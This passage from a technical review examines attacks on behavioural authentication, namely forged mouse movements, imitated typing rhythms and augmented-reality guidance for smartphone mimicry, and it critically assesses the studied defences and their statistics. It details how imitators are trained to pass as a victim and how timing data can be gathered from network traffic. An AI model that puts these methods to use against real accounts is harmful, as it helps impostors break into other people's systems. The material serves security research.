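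A real hand's errors persist, because a hand moving slightly too fast at one moment will still be too fast a hundredth of a second later. In the extreme case, the error is constant for the whole movement, for instance because the attacker aims a little too far to the left. A much smaller velocity error then produces the same average distance. The table compares these cases for an 800-pixel movement lasting 1.6 seconds, sampled 100 times per second.

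| Simulated error | Standard deviation of the velocity error | Average distance from the target, per axis |
|---|---|---|
| Published noise, independent for each sample | 1.84% of average speed | 0.6 pixels |
| Noise corrected for the sampling interval, still independent | 184% | 62 pixels |
| One constant error throughout the movement | 19% | 62 pixels |

The last row is also a simplification, since people correct themselves as they go, but it is much closer to what a person could do by hand.

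Whether errors persist affects the authenticator's decision as well as the cursor's path. The first filters in its network each cover several consecutive velocities, so the network can average out independent errors. Over a whole movement, the published noise changes the average velocity by only about 0.15% of the average speed. Averaging can't remove the error of someone who makes the whole movement 10% too fast. So at the same level of velocity error, persistent errors would probably reduce the attacker's success rate more than independent ones.

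People also correct their errors by sight. The simulation has no such correction, so the position error tends to grow until the movement ends. Someone watching the cursor would presumably steer it towards the prescribed end point, and might be furthest from the target path somewhere in the middle. Mathew and colleagues found that the left hand's larger errors were concentrated between 0.3 and 1.2 cycles per second, a range they connect with slow, voluntary corrections guided by sight. In a movement of 1.6 seconds, a person might have time for only one or two such corrections.

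The one-eighth ratio is also a poor fit for the noise model. It comes from the tracking experiment, where people could keep correcting their position and errors were averaged over the last nine seconds of each ten-second trial. In the simulation, errors accumulate, so the average error grows with the length of the movement. Doubling the number of samples would increase the average distance by about 40% with the same σ.

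Muscles also tend to become less precise as the commands to them get stronger. *On the Role of Physical Interaction on Performance of Object Manipulation* mentions this effect, called signal-dependent motor noise. Qin and colleagues capture part of it by giving faster movements more noise, but they keep the noise level constant within each movement, even as the hand speeds up and slows down.

The noise also leaves out habits that shift every copy in the same direction. The review *Convergent models of handedness and brain lateralization* distinguishes the brain's ability to predict how a limb will respond from its ability to limit errors when something unexpected happens. A person who misjudges how the mouse will respond will presumably make much the same mistake next time, at least until practice corrects it.

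*Data driven user authentication with multi-level behavior profiling* (Fu, 2021) describes adding an angle offset to a standard mouse, so that the cursor moves in a different direction from the hand. The legitimate user practises with it until their behaviour becomes easier to recognise. ISU CyIO, a cybersecurity centre at Iowa State University, links this idea of training the user as well as the machine to the 2022 paper that introduced the dataset. Qin and colleagues don't say whether the logins they used came from a mouse with an offset. If they did, an attacker with habits from an ordinary mouse would start off in the wrong direction each time until they adapted.

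### Why the tracking error may be too large

The tracking experiment may also overstate the errors that matter at login. The cursor trailed the target by about 70 milliseconds, during which a target moving at 16 cm per second covers 1.1 cm, so much of the 1.98 cm error may have come from this delay. An authenticator that starts recording when the movement begins would not register the delay, and a copy that was late but otherwise perfect would match the target exactly.

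Mathew and colleagues also gave their participants only two or three practice trials, and the participants could not know where the target would go next. An attacker can rehearse one known movement for days, but may have no moving target to follow at login and would then have to work from memory. Qin and colleagues recognise both points and say the noise level can be adjusted for them, but they derive only one level.

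Accuracy also varied between participants, whose average errors with the right hand had a standard deviation of 0.37 cm. Those who were accurate with one hand were usually accurate with the other, with a correlation of 0.91. An attacker could therefore look for an unusually accurate person. Someone two standard deviations better than average would still miss by 1.24 cm, or about 40 pixels on that screen, though some of that error would again be lateness.

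The right amount of error is therefore hard to work out from the tracking data, but it's very unlikely to be as small as 0.6 pixels. A better simulation could start from a model of how people move. *Mathematical Feature Representations of Mouse Dynamics for Continuous User Authentication* uses models of human motor control to describe mouse movements, with features based on how far a recorded movement departs from the model's prediction. An attacker could use similar models to simulate plausible errors, and an authenticator could use such features to reject movements that a person wouldn't make.

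A small experiment with people would be more convincing than any of these noise models. The three attackers could each have practised a generated movement and used it in real logins, and the researchers could have submitted the exact generated movements directly for comparison. Recordings of the attempts would also show whether the errors persist, grow with speed or recur from one attempt to the next.

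## Four defences compared on repeated mouse movements

Qin and colleagues replaced one of the ten mouse movements in each simulated attack login with a generated one, and the authenticators accepted 95.2% of these logins when there was no defence. They tested four defences against the same attack: two versions of a feature selector, adversarial training and defensive distillation. They conclude that the improved selector works better than the other three.

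### How the selector learns what to hide

The selector scores the ten movements in each login and passes only the two to five highest-scoring ones to the authenticator. To train the selector, Qin and colleagues need to know how well the authenticator performs with only some of the movements. This is difficult because the authenticator was trained on complete logins and may respond arbitrarily to incomplete ones.

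*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* calls this the artifacts problem and avoids it by filling the gaps. A second network rebuilds a complete login from the kept movements, and the authenticator judges the rebuilt version. A third network does the same using only the hidden movements. The improved selector then trains to minimise

L = (1 − α) l₁ − α l₂ + β l₃

Each l measures how wrong the authenticator's answer is:

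- l₁ is its error on the login rebuilt from the kept movements.
- l₂ is its error on the login rebuilt from the hidden movements.
- l₃ is its error on a generated attack with random noise added, when it sees only the movements that the selector keeps.

The minus sign rewards the selector when the hidden movements are useless for identifying anyone. The third network works against the selector by rebuilding the most recognisable login it can, so the selector is rewarded for keeping any movement that could still identify the user.

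Penalising useful hidden movements also makes a selector less likely to encode its own verdict in its choice of movements, for instance by keeping the third one whenever it classifies the user as an impostor. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* gives an example from image recognition in which a retrained classifier was right 72% of the time from a single irrelevant pixel, because the pixel's position encoded the answer.

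Qin and colleagues set α to the share of movements that the selector keeps, so it is 0.2 for two movements and 0.5 for five. They try different values of β to find the one that catches the most attacks while keeping accuracy on ordinary logins close to the basic selector's. The basic selector leaves out l₃, so it never trains on attacks.

A made-up example shows what β does. Suppose the selector keeps two movements and is deciding between two pairs:

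| | l₁ | l₂ | l₃ | L with β = 0 | L with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Pair B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Pair A identifies people slightly better, so the basic selector chooses it. But the authenticator performs badly against attacks when given pair A, and a β of 0.2 is enough for the improved selector to choose pair B.

In training, a generator produces all ten movements of an attack login, while the simulated attacker in the tests forges only one. The authenticator also judges the training attacks without the rebuilding step, so the artifacts problem for l₃ returns. The finished system seems to have the same problem, since Qin and colleagues describe it as multiplying the hidden movements by zero and passing the result straight to the authenticator.

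### Adversarial training and distillation as Qin and colleagues used them

For adversarial training, Qin and colleagues generated the added attack samples with the same kind of network that the attacker uses.

For distillation, they trained a second authenticator on the first one's softened scores. If the first network's raw score for "user" exceeds its raw score for "impostor" by z, its softened confidence is

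1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

where T is the temperature. A lead of z = 5 gives a confidence of 99.3% at a temperature of 1, but only 62% at 10, the value that Qin and colleagues used.

Dividing z by 10 never changes its sign, so the softened labels leave the boundary between user and impostor where it was. Nothing in the procedure trains the second network to accept a smaller region. An attacker who can replace a whole movement doesn't depend on the small changes that distillation guards against, so there is little reason to expect the defence to help.

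### Attacks caught and accuracy lost

The "true positives" that Qin and colleagues count under attack are rejected attackers, whereas Zhao and colleagues use the term for legitimate users whom the system lets in.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that the authenticators rejected and the percentage of ordinary test logins that they classified correctly, averaged over 18 users.

| Defence | Attacks rejected | Attacks rejected when the attacker knows the selector | Ordinary accuracy |
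|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | – | 91.3 |
| Distillation | 11.8 | – | 89.6 |
| Adversarial training | 19.5 | – | 87.6 |
| Basic selector, 2 movements | 64.4 | 31.7 | 71.7 |
| Basic selector, 3 movements | 61.4 | 32.7 | 76.4 |
| Basic selector, 4 movements | 56.9 | 28.5 | 80.5 |
| Basic selector, 5 movements | 38.8 | 24.5 | 85.2 |
| Improved selector, 2 movements | 72.4 | 38.4 | 70.2 |
| Improved selector, 3 movements | 67.4 | 31.6 | 75.1 |
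| Improved selector, 4 movements | 65.8 | 30.3 | 80.9 |
| Improved selector, 5 movements | 46.3 | 28.4 | 85.1 |

The improved selector catches far more attacks than adversarial training or distillation if the attacker doesn't know about it, but its lead is much smaller if the attacker does. With five movements, it rejects 28.4% of attacks in the worst case, compared with 19.5% for adversarial training, so more than 70% still succeed. Qin and colleagues report this difference as a relative improvement of 45.6%.

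The selector's gains also come with a large loss of accuracy. With two movements, the system gets almost 30% of ordinary logins wrong, compared with under 9% without a defence. Qin and colleagues consider the loss acceptable with five movements, where accuracy drops by about six percentage points.

The tables don't show whether these extra errors are impostors getting in or users being turned away. This matters for interpreting the rejection rates, because an authenticator that rejected everybody would catch every attack. Probably about half the test logins were genuine, in which case its accuracy would be about 50%. If all 18 people had contributed equally, its accuracy would be 94%, better than any defence here. For one user, the improved selector with three movements rejected 68.7% of attacks but classified only 49% of ordinary logins correctly.

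Qin and colleagues left each authenticator's threshold at its default value. A fairer comparison would adjust the thresholds until every defence rejected the legitimate user equally often, then count the attacks that succeeded. The researchers plot the trade-off between these two errors for only one of the 18 users, and for that user the selector does better than no selector.

### Against an attacker who knows the selector

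Adversarial training and distillation faced an attacker with full access to the authenticator, whereas the selector's best results are against an attacker who doesn't know the selector exists. Zhao and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. By that standard, the fair comparison uses the selector's results against an attacker who knows both the authenticator and the selector.

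Qin and colleagues compared the defences with one-tailed paired t-tests over the 18 users. The p-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the two defences were equally good. Against the informed attacker, the improved selector's p-values compared with adversarial training are 0.064, 0.144, 0.160 and 0.243 for two, three, four and five movements. Only the two-movement result is significant at their threshold of 0.1, and none is significant at the more usual 0.05. The p-value is highest for five movements, the only setting where the selector's accuracy comes close to that of adversarial training.

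The advantage over distillation is better supported, with p-values from 0.006 to 0.040. But all these tests rely on the same three attackers. Many individual rejection rates are close to zero, one third, two thirds or one, as they would be if an authenticator accepted either nearly all or almost none of each attacker's logins. The results might have been noticeably different with three other attackers.

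The informed attacker could also have done better. Qin and colleagues limit this attacker to generators whose movements the selector keeps, which sometimes makes the attack less effective. With five movements, one user's authenticator rejected 0.4% of attacks from the uninformed attacker and 30.7% from the informed one. The informed attacker could ignore the extra knowledge in such cases. If the attacker could use whichever of the two choices worked better for each user, the average rejection rate with five movements would be 25.2% instead of 28.4%.

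Qin and colleagues also don't describe training the generators against the selector and the authenticator together. A determined attacker would surely try this, since it might produce a forged movement that the selector keeps and the authenticator accepts.

### Would a random selector do as well?

If the attacker doesn't know the selector, much of the gain comes from the selector discarding the forged movement. Qin and colleagues recognise this and note that the forged movement is more likely to be kept when the selector keeps more movements. A selector that kept movements at random would benefit in the same way.

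As a rough illustration, suppose the authenticator rejects 90% of attacks when the selector hides the forged movement and none when the selector keeps it. A random selector would then reject 72%, 63%, 54% and 45% of attacks with two, three, four and five movements. The improved selector's rates are 72%, 67%, 66% and 46%. The 90% is a guess, and is probably too high for two movements, where the authenticator is not very accurate even on ordinary logins. But the rates are close enough that Qin and colleagues should have tested a random selector before crediting their method with finding the robust movements.

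Limiting the attacker's options also helps against an attacker who knows the selector. Without a selector, the attacker can choose the best of ten generators. When the selector keeps two movements, only two generators remain, and even a random pair would exclude the best one 80% of the time. The results therefore don't show how much of the remaining gain comes from selecting movements that are hard to copy, which is what Qin and colleagues designed the selector to do.

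Comparing the two selectors comes closer to answering this, because only the improved one trains on attacks. For 12 of the 18 users, the two selectors have identical rejection rates, to three decimal places, in all eight attack settings. Perhaps no value of β improved on the basic selector for these users. But for two of the 12, the selectors differ in accuracy on ordinary logins, which is hard to explain if they were the same and suggests an error in one of the tables.

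The average gain therefore comes from the other six users. With two movements and an attacker who doesn't know the selector, the average rejection rate rises from 64.4% to 72.4%. More than two thirds of that increase comes from one user, whose authenticator went from rejecting no attacks to rejecting all of them. None of the four gains over the basic selector in this scenario is significant at the 0.05 level.

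### Why adversarial training failed

Qin and colleagues blame the conflict between labels: an authenticator that learns to reject generated movements may start rejecting the real user's similar ones.

On average, adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, less than any version of the selector did, but it still let in 80.5% of the attacks. This is the opposite of the predicted result, an authenticator that catches attacks but rejects its owner.

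The individual results fit the argument better. Adversarial training worked very well for three users, whose authenticators rejected 85% to 100% of attacks but lost about 8 to 11 points of accuracy. For the other 15 users, accuracy dropped by an average of 2.6 points, and the authenticators caught about 4% of attacks, no more than before. So the defence reduced accuracy where it worked, but three users are few, and another user lost about 11 points without any benefit.

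The conflict between labels should also be mild when the attacker forges only one movement. The other nine are still the attacker's own, which gives the authenticator plenty of evidence for the correct label, "impostor". An authenticator that learned to weigh all ten movements could reject the login even if the forged one copied the user's perfectly. The conflict would become serious if the attacker could copy all ten.

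A simpler explanation for the failure is that Qin and colleagues describe only one round of retraining. A new authenticator may reject the old attack samples and still accept different ones that newly trained generators can find. Stronger versions of adversarial training generate new attacks throughout training, so the classifier keeps encountering whatever currently fools it. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) cites work by Madry and colleagues that does this. Qin and colleagues did not report trying it, so their result is weak evidence of how well the stronger versions would work.

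Retraining can have a narrow effect, as Zhao and colleagues found in their random-input experiments. When they added random feature vectors labelled as impostors to the training set, their classifiers learned to reject most such vectors. This helped much less against feature vectors computed from random series of touch coordinates, which occupy a tiny part of the feature space that the added vectors rarely reached. The linear SVM accepted 44% of these series, down from 45%. After they added some of the random series to the training set as well, all four touch classifiers accepted 1% or less.

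This retraining did little harm to legitimate users. With the random vectors alone, the equal error rate (EER) stayed the same or improved in 13 of 16 set-ups, and it rose by 1.5 to 5 percentage points in the other three. This shows that a defender can label a lot of accepted space as hostile without much harm. It doesn't refute the argument about conflicting labels, because Zhao and colleagues drew their random vectors from a distribution that leans away from the user's average, and a good imitation would be much closer to the user.

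### The missing test without noise

The broader claim is that defences designed for direct attacks fail when a person has to perform the attack. Supporting it would require an experiment that varies only the copying error. Qin and colleagues add noise to the generated movement in every attack test, so they can't tell whether adversarial training and distillation fail because of the copying error or because the attacker replaces an entire movement.

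The second explanation seems much more likely. With the published noise, the simulated copies are within about half a pixel of their targets on average, which is close to a direct attack. The defences would probably have failed in much the same way if the same authenticators had been given the exact movements.

Copying errors are also unlikely to have helped the attacker much. Noise sometimes pushes a rejected target into the acceptance region, but an attacker with full access would normally choose a target well inside it. Larger errors should then lower the success rate, with or without a defence. A performing attacker's advantage over the usual image attacker is the freedom to make large changes, which an attacker who injects data into a behavioural authenticator also has.

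The noise could still affect the choice of defence. A selector that keeps movements with narrow tolerances should become more useful as the copying error increases, but there is no obvious reason why distillation would. Testing this would require a range of noise levels, from zero to what people produce. The study would also need a test with small, direct changes to mouse data, to check whether the standard defences work in the setting they were built for.

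### Choosing features that an attacker cannot change

Choosing features with an attacker in mind is an older idea. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, look for the set of features θ that maximises

G(θ) + λS(θ)

Here G is the classifier's accuracy, S is the average number of changes an attacker must make to avoid detection, and λ is the weight given to security relative to accuracy. This method chooses one set for all inputs, whereas Qin and colleagues choose again for every login. They say this preserves more accuracy, but they did not test a fixed set on their own data.

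Zhang and colleagues warn that ordinary feature selection can make a classifier easier to fool, because an attacker may have fewer features to change. In a spam filter with a vocabulary of 500 words, their selection method consistently caught more disguised spam than ordinary selection, with no significant loss of accuracy on undisguised email. However, a spammer who knew which words the filter used could still get a message past it almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

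Bao and colleagues disagree with the warning, arguing that a fair comparison should divide the size of the attacker's change by the number of features. Suppose a filter with 400 words takes 20 changes to fool and one with 100 words takes 10. Zhang and colleagues would call the smaller filter less secure because it takes fewer changes, but Bao and colleagues would call it more secure because the spammer has to change 10% of the words instead of 5%. They found that classifiers with fewer features were somewhat less accurate but required larger relative changes to fool, and that the resulting attacks stood out more from genuine samples.

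Which measure is better depends on what makes the attack difficult. If the defender looks for unusual samples, the relative change matters, because a heavily altered sample is easier to spot. If the attacker has to perform the change, the number of things they must get right matters more. In the mouse login, the attacker learns one movement whether the authenticator receives ten or two. If the selector keeps the forged movement, it makes up a tenth of the evidence when the authenticator receives ten movements and half when it receives two. Hiding movements could therefore help an attacker when the selector keeps the forged one.

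The closest parallel to a performed attack is Zhang and colleagues' experiment with malicious PDF files. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF, but removing them may break the file. They built this limit into the simulated attack, and their method then chose features that tended to have higher values in malicious files, which an attacker can't easily lower to match a harmless file. The method caught more attacks than ordinary feature selection in most cases, but the results varied a lot, and few of the differences were significant when the attacker had full access.

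An authenticator could apply the same principle by favouring movements that people find hard to reproduce. Qin and colleagues intend this, but their noise depends only on a movement's average speed, so two movements with the same average speed count as equally hard to copy, even if one is a straight line and the other a tight loop. Measurements of how accurately people copy each movement would be better training data for the selector.

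### Random projection

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense in Behavioral Authentication Systems Through Random Projections* (Islam and Anam, 2024) defends behavioural classifiers by changing their training data. The user's device compresses each sample by multiplying it by a secret random matrix, then approximately reverses the operation to produce a sample close to the original. The device repeats this with several matrices and sends the altered samples to the authenticator along with the originals.

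Islam and Anam tested the method on voice samples from 86 people and drawing patterns from 193. They attacked the classifiers with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which adjusts every feature, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which adjusts only the most influential ones.

| | Voice, ordinary training | Voice, with projection | Drawing, ordinary training | Drawing, with projection |
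|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM success (%) | 99.08 | 1.28 | 83.37 | 1.07 |
| JSMA success (%) | 99.12 | 1.77 | 83.46 | 9.27 |
| Validation accuracy (%) | 93.85 | 99.69 | 81.21 | 99.88 |

These numbers look much better than those for any defence in the mouse study, but the attack is much weaker. Islam and Anam generated the attack samples against the undefended classifier, then submitted them to the defended one. They justify this by assuming that the attacker doesn't know the secret matrices and so can't train a similar classifier. Tan and colleagues' mouse attacks also succeeded much less often when the substitute classifier was of a different type from the authenticator, even without a defence. An attack's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that the defended classifier is robust.

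An attacker might still get around the secret matrices. Islam and Anam assume the attacker knows how the random matrices are distributed and can intercept the users' original samples. Such an attacker could draw other matrices from the same distribution, train several defended classifiers and look for samples that fool all of them. The attacker could also query the real authenticator and learn from its decisions. Islam and Anam leave the question of how likely a well-informed attacker is to succeed to future work.

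The accuracy figures may also be inflated. Islam and Anam set aside 20% of the noisy data for validation. Each original sample has several altered versions, so some may have ended up in the training data and others in the validation data. The classifier would then have been tested partly on versions of samples it had trained on. This could explain why accuracy on drawings rose by almost 19 percentage points after noise was added, though Islam and Anam attribute the improvement to more varied training data.

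All these attacks feed samples directly to the model, and it is hard to imagine a person reproducing them. The most successful changes to the normalised features were 0.001 for voice and 0.0001 for drawings. A person's ordinary variation between attempts is surely much larger. Random projection may help against injected samples, but the experiments don't test it against someone who draws or speaks a convincing imitation.

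### Work since 2024

Researchers in this field have mostly used random projection to protect privacy. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning for Behavioral Authentication Systems* (Islam and Rafiq, 2023) uses it to protect users' behavioural data. A 2026 follow-up, *RUIP-BA* (Islam, Hasan and colleagues), combines it with local differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to each person's data before the data is shared. Protecting privacy does not require the authenticator to reject a skilled imitator.

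In other recent work, Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues study attackers who plant a backdoor in a phone's behavioural authenticator by tampering with its training data. *LABBA* (2026) uses a language model to support behavioural authentication, and its threat model includes both imitation and generated samples near the acceptance threshold. A sample near the threshold would be a poor target for an attacker who has to perform it.

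*BioMoTouch* (2026) tries to make behaviour hard to copy by combining signals from a phone's touchscreen with measurements of how the phone moves. It reports a false acceptance rate (FAR) below 0.90% under artificial replication, mimicry and puppet attacks. Its equal error rate is 0.27%, so its resistance doesn't appear to come from rejecting legitimate users, as the mouse selector's may. An attacker has to get the touch and the phone's motion right in the same gesture, whereas the mouse attacker could succeed with one good movement out of ten.

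## Typing rhythms imitated with feedback

In *I can be You* (2013), Tey, Gupta and Gao trained 84 people to type a password in somebody else's rhythm and recorded how often a detector accepted them. The participants made real copying errors, whereas Qin and colleagues later only simulated such errors, for mouse movements.

Some login systems check the user's typing rhythm as well as the password, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. The attacker in this study knows the password and only has to match the rhythm.

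### How the detector compares rhythms

The detector measures how long the typist holds each key down (the hold time) and the time between pressing one key and pressing the next (the inter-key time). An eight-character password has eight hold times and seven inter-key times, so each attempt becomes a list of 15 numbers.

From the victim's own attempts, the detector calculates the average m of each timing and its typical deviation d, which is how far the victim usually is from that average. It scores a new attempt t by its scaled Manhattan distance:

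distance = |t₁ − m₁| / d₁ + |t₂ − m₂| / d₂ + … + |t₁₅ − m₁₅| / d₁₅

The detector accepts the attempt if the distance is below a threshold. Dividing by d gives errors more weight in timings where the victim is consistent.

Suppose the victim takes 120 milliseconds on average from pressing "s" to pressing "e", with a typical deviation of 10, and holds "s" down for 90 milliseconds, with a typical deviation of 30.

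| | Inter-key time (ms) | Hold time (ms) | Scaled Manhattan distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's average | 120 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt A | 140 | 90 | 2 | 20 |
| Attempt B | 120 | 120 | 1 | 30 |

Attempt B is further off in milliseconds, but the detector scores it as closer because its error is in a timing that varies a lot in the victim's own typing. Ordinary Euclidean distance ignores this variation and ranks the two attempts in the opposite order. An imitator who doesn't know how much each of the victim's timings varies can't tell which errors matter more.

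Araujo and colleagues designed this detector, and it did best of 14 in a comparison by Killourhy and Maxion. Tey and colleagues used a weaker version that left out the time from releasing one key to pressing the next, partly because they thought it would confuse the participants. In the original tests, adding that timing reduced the false acceptance rate (FAR) from 5.59% to 1.89%, while the false rejection rate (FRR) hardly changed. The timing equals the inter-key time minus the hold time, so a perfect imitator would match it automatically. It might still catch imperfect imitators, but Tey and colleagues left that question for later work.

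### Practising with Mimesis

The participants practised with a program called Mimesis, which compared each attempt with the victim's average rhythm. It gave the attempt a score out of 100 and plotted the last 20 scores. It also listed the victim's timings and the participant's, with the penalty for each difference, and drew the rhythm as a row of circles separated by bars. The size of the circles showed the hold times, and the height of the bars showed the inter-key times. Large errors appeared in red and close matches in another colour, with an alert above the worst error. Participants could also practise part of the password separately.

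An earlier study by Rundhaug also gave imitators feedback on their typing, but its 21 participants got only 9.7% closer to their victims' rhythms. Mimesis shows the imitator more directly what to change next. Of the 84 participants, 51 relied mainly on the drawing and 23 on the numbers. Those who used either said they needed it mostly at the start, to get the rhythm right, and after that they usually typed by feel.

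The experiment had four stages:

1. Participants typed a given password 200 times in their usual way. The easy password was "serndele", which needs little finger movement, and the hard one was "ths.ouR2".
2. A week later, 84 of them practised for 30 to 45 minutes, each imitating one of ten randomly chosen victims with the same password. Mimesis knew the victim's averages but not the deviations, so it scored attempts by Euclidean distance.
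3. After another week, 14 selected participants repeated this for 20 minutes.
4. Following a short break, the same 14 practised with full information, including the deviations, and Mimesis scored them by the distance that the detector actually used. They could take up to two hours and earn a bonus.

### How much the imitators improved

The table shows the percentage of attempts that the detector accepted before and after the first practice session.

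| | Easy password | Hard password |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice, all tries | 24 | 20 |
| During practice, all tries | 47 | 29 |
| During practice, best 20 consecutive tries | 63 | 42 |

Tey and colleagues emphasise the last row because the full set of tries includes early experiments and attempts by people who had become bored. That concern is reasonable, but a person's best 20 consecutive tries will look better than their usual performance even if they learn nothing. Someone who made 200 independent tries, each with a 24% chance of passing, would pass about 45% of the time in their best run of 20. With a 20% chance, they would pass nearly 40% of the time in that run, not far below the 42% reported for the hard password. The effect on a group's average would be smaller if most people almost never passed and a few often did, but the best 20 tries are still a poor comparison with an ordinary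 average from before practice.

It is fairer to compare all tries before practice with all tries during practice. The improvement on the easy password is still large and highly significant. On the hard password, the rise from 20% to 29% is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.081). But Tey and colleagues used a test meant for two separate groups, even though the same people typed before and during practice. A test that compared each person with themselves would probably have been more sensitive, so the imitators may well have learned something on the hard password too.

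The 14 selected participants did much better. In their best runs, the detector accepted 77% of attempts in the first practice session, 84% in the second and 99% with full information. The researchers had picked them partly for their enthusiasm and early progress, so the 99% is weak evidence of what an average attacker could do. It also overstates how often the 14 would pass on a single try, because a person who passes 85% to 90% of the time would typically have a best run of about 99% in 200 tries. A pass rate of 85% to 90% would still be more than enough against a system that allows several attempts.

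The rise from 84% to 99% is significant (p = 0.022), but the final stage changed several things at once. The imitators knew the deviations, had more time and could earn more money. Knowing the deviations probably helped a lot, since Mimesis was now scoring the imitators as the detector would. A control group with the bonus and the extra time but only partial information could have shown how much this knowledge helped.

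In the first practice session, 47 of the 84 people reached their best run in less than 20 minutes, and with full information 9 of the 14 did so in 20 minutes or less. Two others kept improving for nearly two hours, and one of them earned the full bonus.

By Tey and colleagues' measure, the imitators' timings also varied about a third less during practice than before it. So the discrepancy shrank both because their timings moved closer to the victim's average and because they varied less. People who already typed consistently or fast were no better at imitating than others.

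### Too few recordings and the wrong distance

The partial-information stage represents an attacker who has only a few recordings of the victim. Tey and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing 10 of a participant's attempts at random and using them to estimate the averages and deviations. The estimated average was within 10% of the true one 74% of the time, but the estimated deviation was close to the true one only 21% of the time.

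Deviations are harder to estimate because they depend on the spread of the samples, and a few samples can easily be more or less spread out than usual. Even if the timings followed a normal distribution, a deviation estimated from 10 samples would typically be wrong by about 20%. Halving that error takes about four times as many samples.

Mimesis therefore gave feedback on the Euclidean distance, which correlated only loosely with the distance the detector used (0.54 across the attempts from the first three stages). An imitator who reduced a large error in a timing where the victim was erratic, but increased a smaller error in one where the victim was consistent, could get a higher score while moving further from being accepted.

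Something like this seems to have happened to several people. In the first practice session, 56 of the 84 participants improved, 12 stayed the same and 16 got worse, even though the comparison used their best 20 tries. In another session with the same feedback, six of the 14 selected participants improved, four stayed the same and four got worse. The one who finished that session with the lowest acceptance rate had moved closer to the victim by Euclidean distance but had improved little on the distance that counted for acceptance.

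This is modelling error. The imitators were getting better at reproducing what Mimesis rewarded, but Mimesis based its feedback on an incomplete model of the detector.

A real attacker with 10 recordings would be worse off than these imitators, because Mimesis appears to have used averages from all of the victim's data. About a quarter of the averages computed from 10 recordings would be off by more than 10%.

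But an attacker may be able to get more data without installing anything on the victim's computer. *A Study of the Imitation, Collection and Usability Issues of Keystroke Biometrics* (Tey, 2013) estimated people's inter-key times from the network traffic that Google's search suggestions produced as they typed. With at least 20 samples of a pair of keys, the estimate of the average inter-key time was less than 20% off. The traffic presumably contains no information about hold times, which make up more than half of what the detector measures.

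### Closer to the victim's average than the victim

Tey and colleagues plot detailed results for one victim and the two people who imitated that victim with full information. At the original threshold, the detector wrongly rejected the victim 20% of the time and accepted nearly every attempt by the imitators. Tightening the threshold until the two error rates were equal brought both to 70%, so the detector accepted the imitators about 70% of the time and the victim only about 30%.

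The imitators were closer to the victim's average rhythm than the victim usually was. The victim typed normally, so their attempts were scattered around the average, while the imitators had practised matching it, using a program that showed them their mistakes. No threshold on distance from the average can separate the two, because the detector accepts every attempt within the threshold and can't penalise one for being too close. A system that compared several logins might detect that they varied too little, though an imitator could presumably add variation on purpose.

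A small acceptance region, like that of the distance-based classifier in Zhao and colleagues' simulation, protects well against random inputs but much less well against a person who knows where its centre is and can practise matching it.

A stricter threshold would also reject real users more often, because their typing changes with circumstances. In an experiment with 111 people, Tey found that conditions such as exercise, background music and playing games raised the FRR by an average of 3.6 percentage points for one classifier and 5.0 for another.

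### A match without any practice

One participant passed as her victim more than 80% of the time in the first stage, before she had seen any information about the victim's rhythm. She had the easy password, and her natural typing happened to be similar enough to the victim's. Tey and colleagues estimate that an organisation with ten valuable targets could expect one such match from a team of 84 attackers.

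This estimate rests on a single case, so the true value could be much lower or higher. It may be too low for an attacker who can choose the imitator, because each participant was paired with only one victim. Comparing every team member with every target would give ten times as many chances of a match. An attacker could then search for a suitable imitator instead of training one, as researchers have also tried with walking.

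These natural matches are more likely with a lenient detector, and this one accepted strangers 20% to 24% of the time when they weren't trying to imitate anyone, far more often than NIST allows. Tey and colleagues conclude that keystroke biometrics is unsuitable for authentication. Their results support this well for the detector they tested, but an imitator would have found it harder to fool a system with a much lower initial error rate.

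### Guidance while typing on a smartphone

In *Augmented Reality-based Mimicry Attacks on Behaviour-Based Smartphone Authentication*, Khan, Hengartner and Vogel (2018) tested a stricter system. A touchscreen can record timing, where a finger lands, how hard it presses and how large the contact area is. Their authenticator used 24 features for each pair of consecutive keys and accepted a password if at least 60% of its pairs passed. It accepted strangers 0.2% to 3% of the time, depending on the password, and the real user 78% to 95% of the time.

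Nobody can consciously control 24 features per pair of keys, but many of them are redundant. For example, the time between two key presses is the hold time plus the gap between releasing the first key and pressing the next. Khan and colleagues reduced the list to six: hold time, gap, pressure, contact area and the horizontal and vertical position of the finger. Hold time, pressure and contact area hardly varied from key to key for a given victim, so the imitator could learn one value of each for the whole keyboard.

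The 60% rule helped the imitators as well. They could get two of the seven pairs wrong in "monkey" and four of the ten in "Igur39", according to *Mimicry Attacks on Smartphone Keystroke Authentication* (Khan, Hengartner and Vogel, 2020), an extended version of the study.

In a first experiment, ten people each practised three passwords on a training app. Once they had passed six times in a row with a password, they put the phone down for 30 seconds and then tried to log in without help. They completed the training for 24 of the 30 attacks. Seven of those 24 attacks failed all three login tries, and only two attacks succeeded on the first try.

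The imitators apparently lost accuracy when the app stopped guiding them. Among those who failed, the time between keystrokes changed by an average of 15 milliseconds from the second-to-last successful practice attempt to the last, and by 24 milliseconds from the last success to the first failed attack. A success and a failure would be expected to differ more than two successes, but people who had just passed six times in a row would rarely fail straight afterwards if nothing had changed.

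Khan and colleagues point out that Tey's participants never faced this change, because they did all their imitation in the training program. Tey's acceptance rates are therefore for people who could see the victim's rhythm and their own last mistake before every try. An attacker logging in to a website from their own computer may have that help, but somebody holding a stolen phone is less likely to.

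Khan and colleagues found two ways to guide the attacker during the login. In the augmented-reality version, the attacker types on the victim's phone with their own phone positioned above it. The attacker's phone shows a camera view of the victim's keyboard, with a target that moves from key to key in the victim's rhythm. In the simpler version, marks on a transparent film show where to tap, and a beep signals when to move to the next key.

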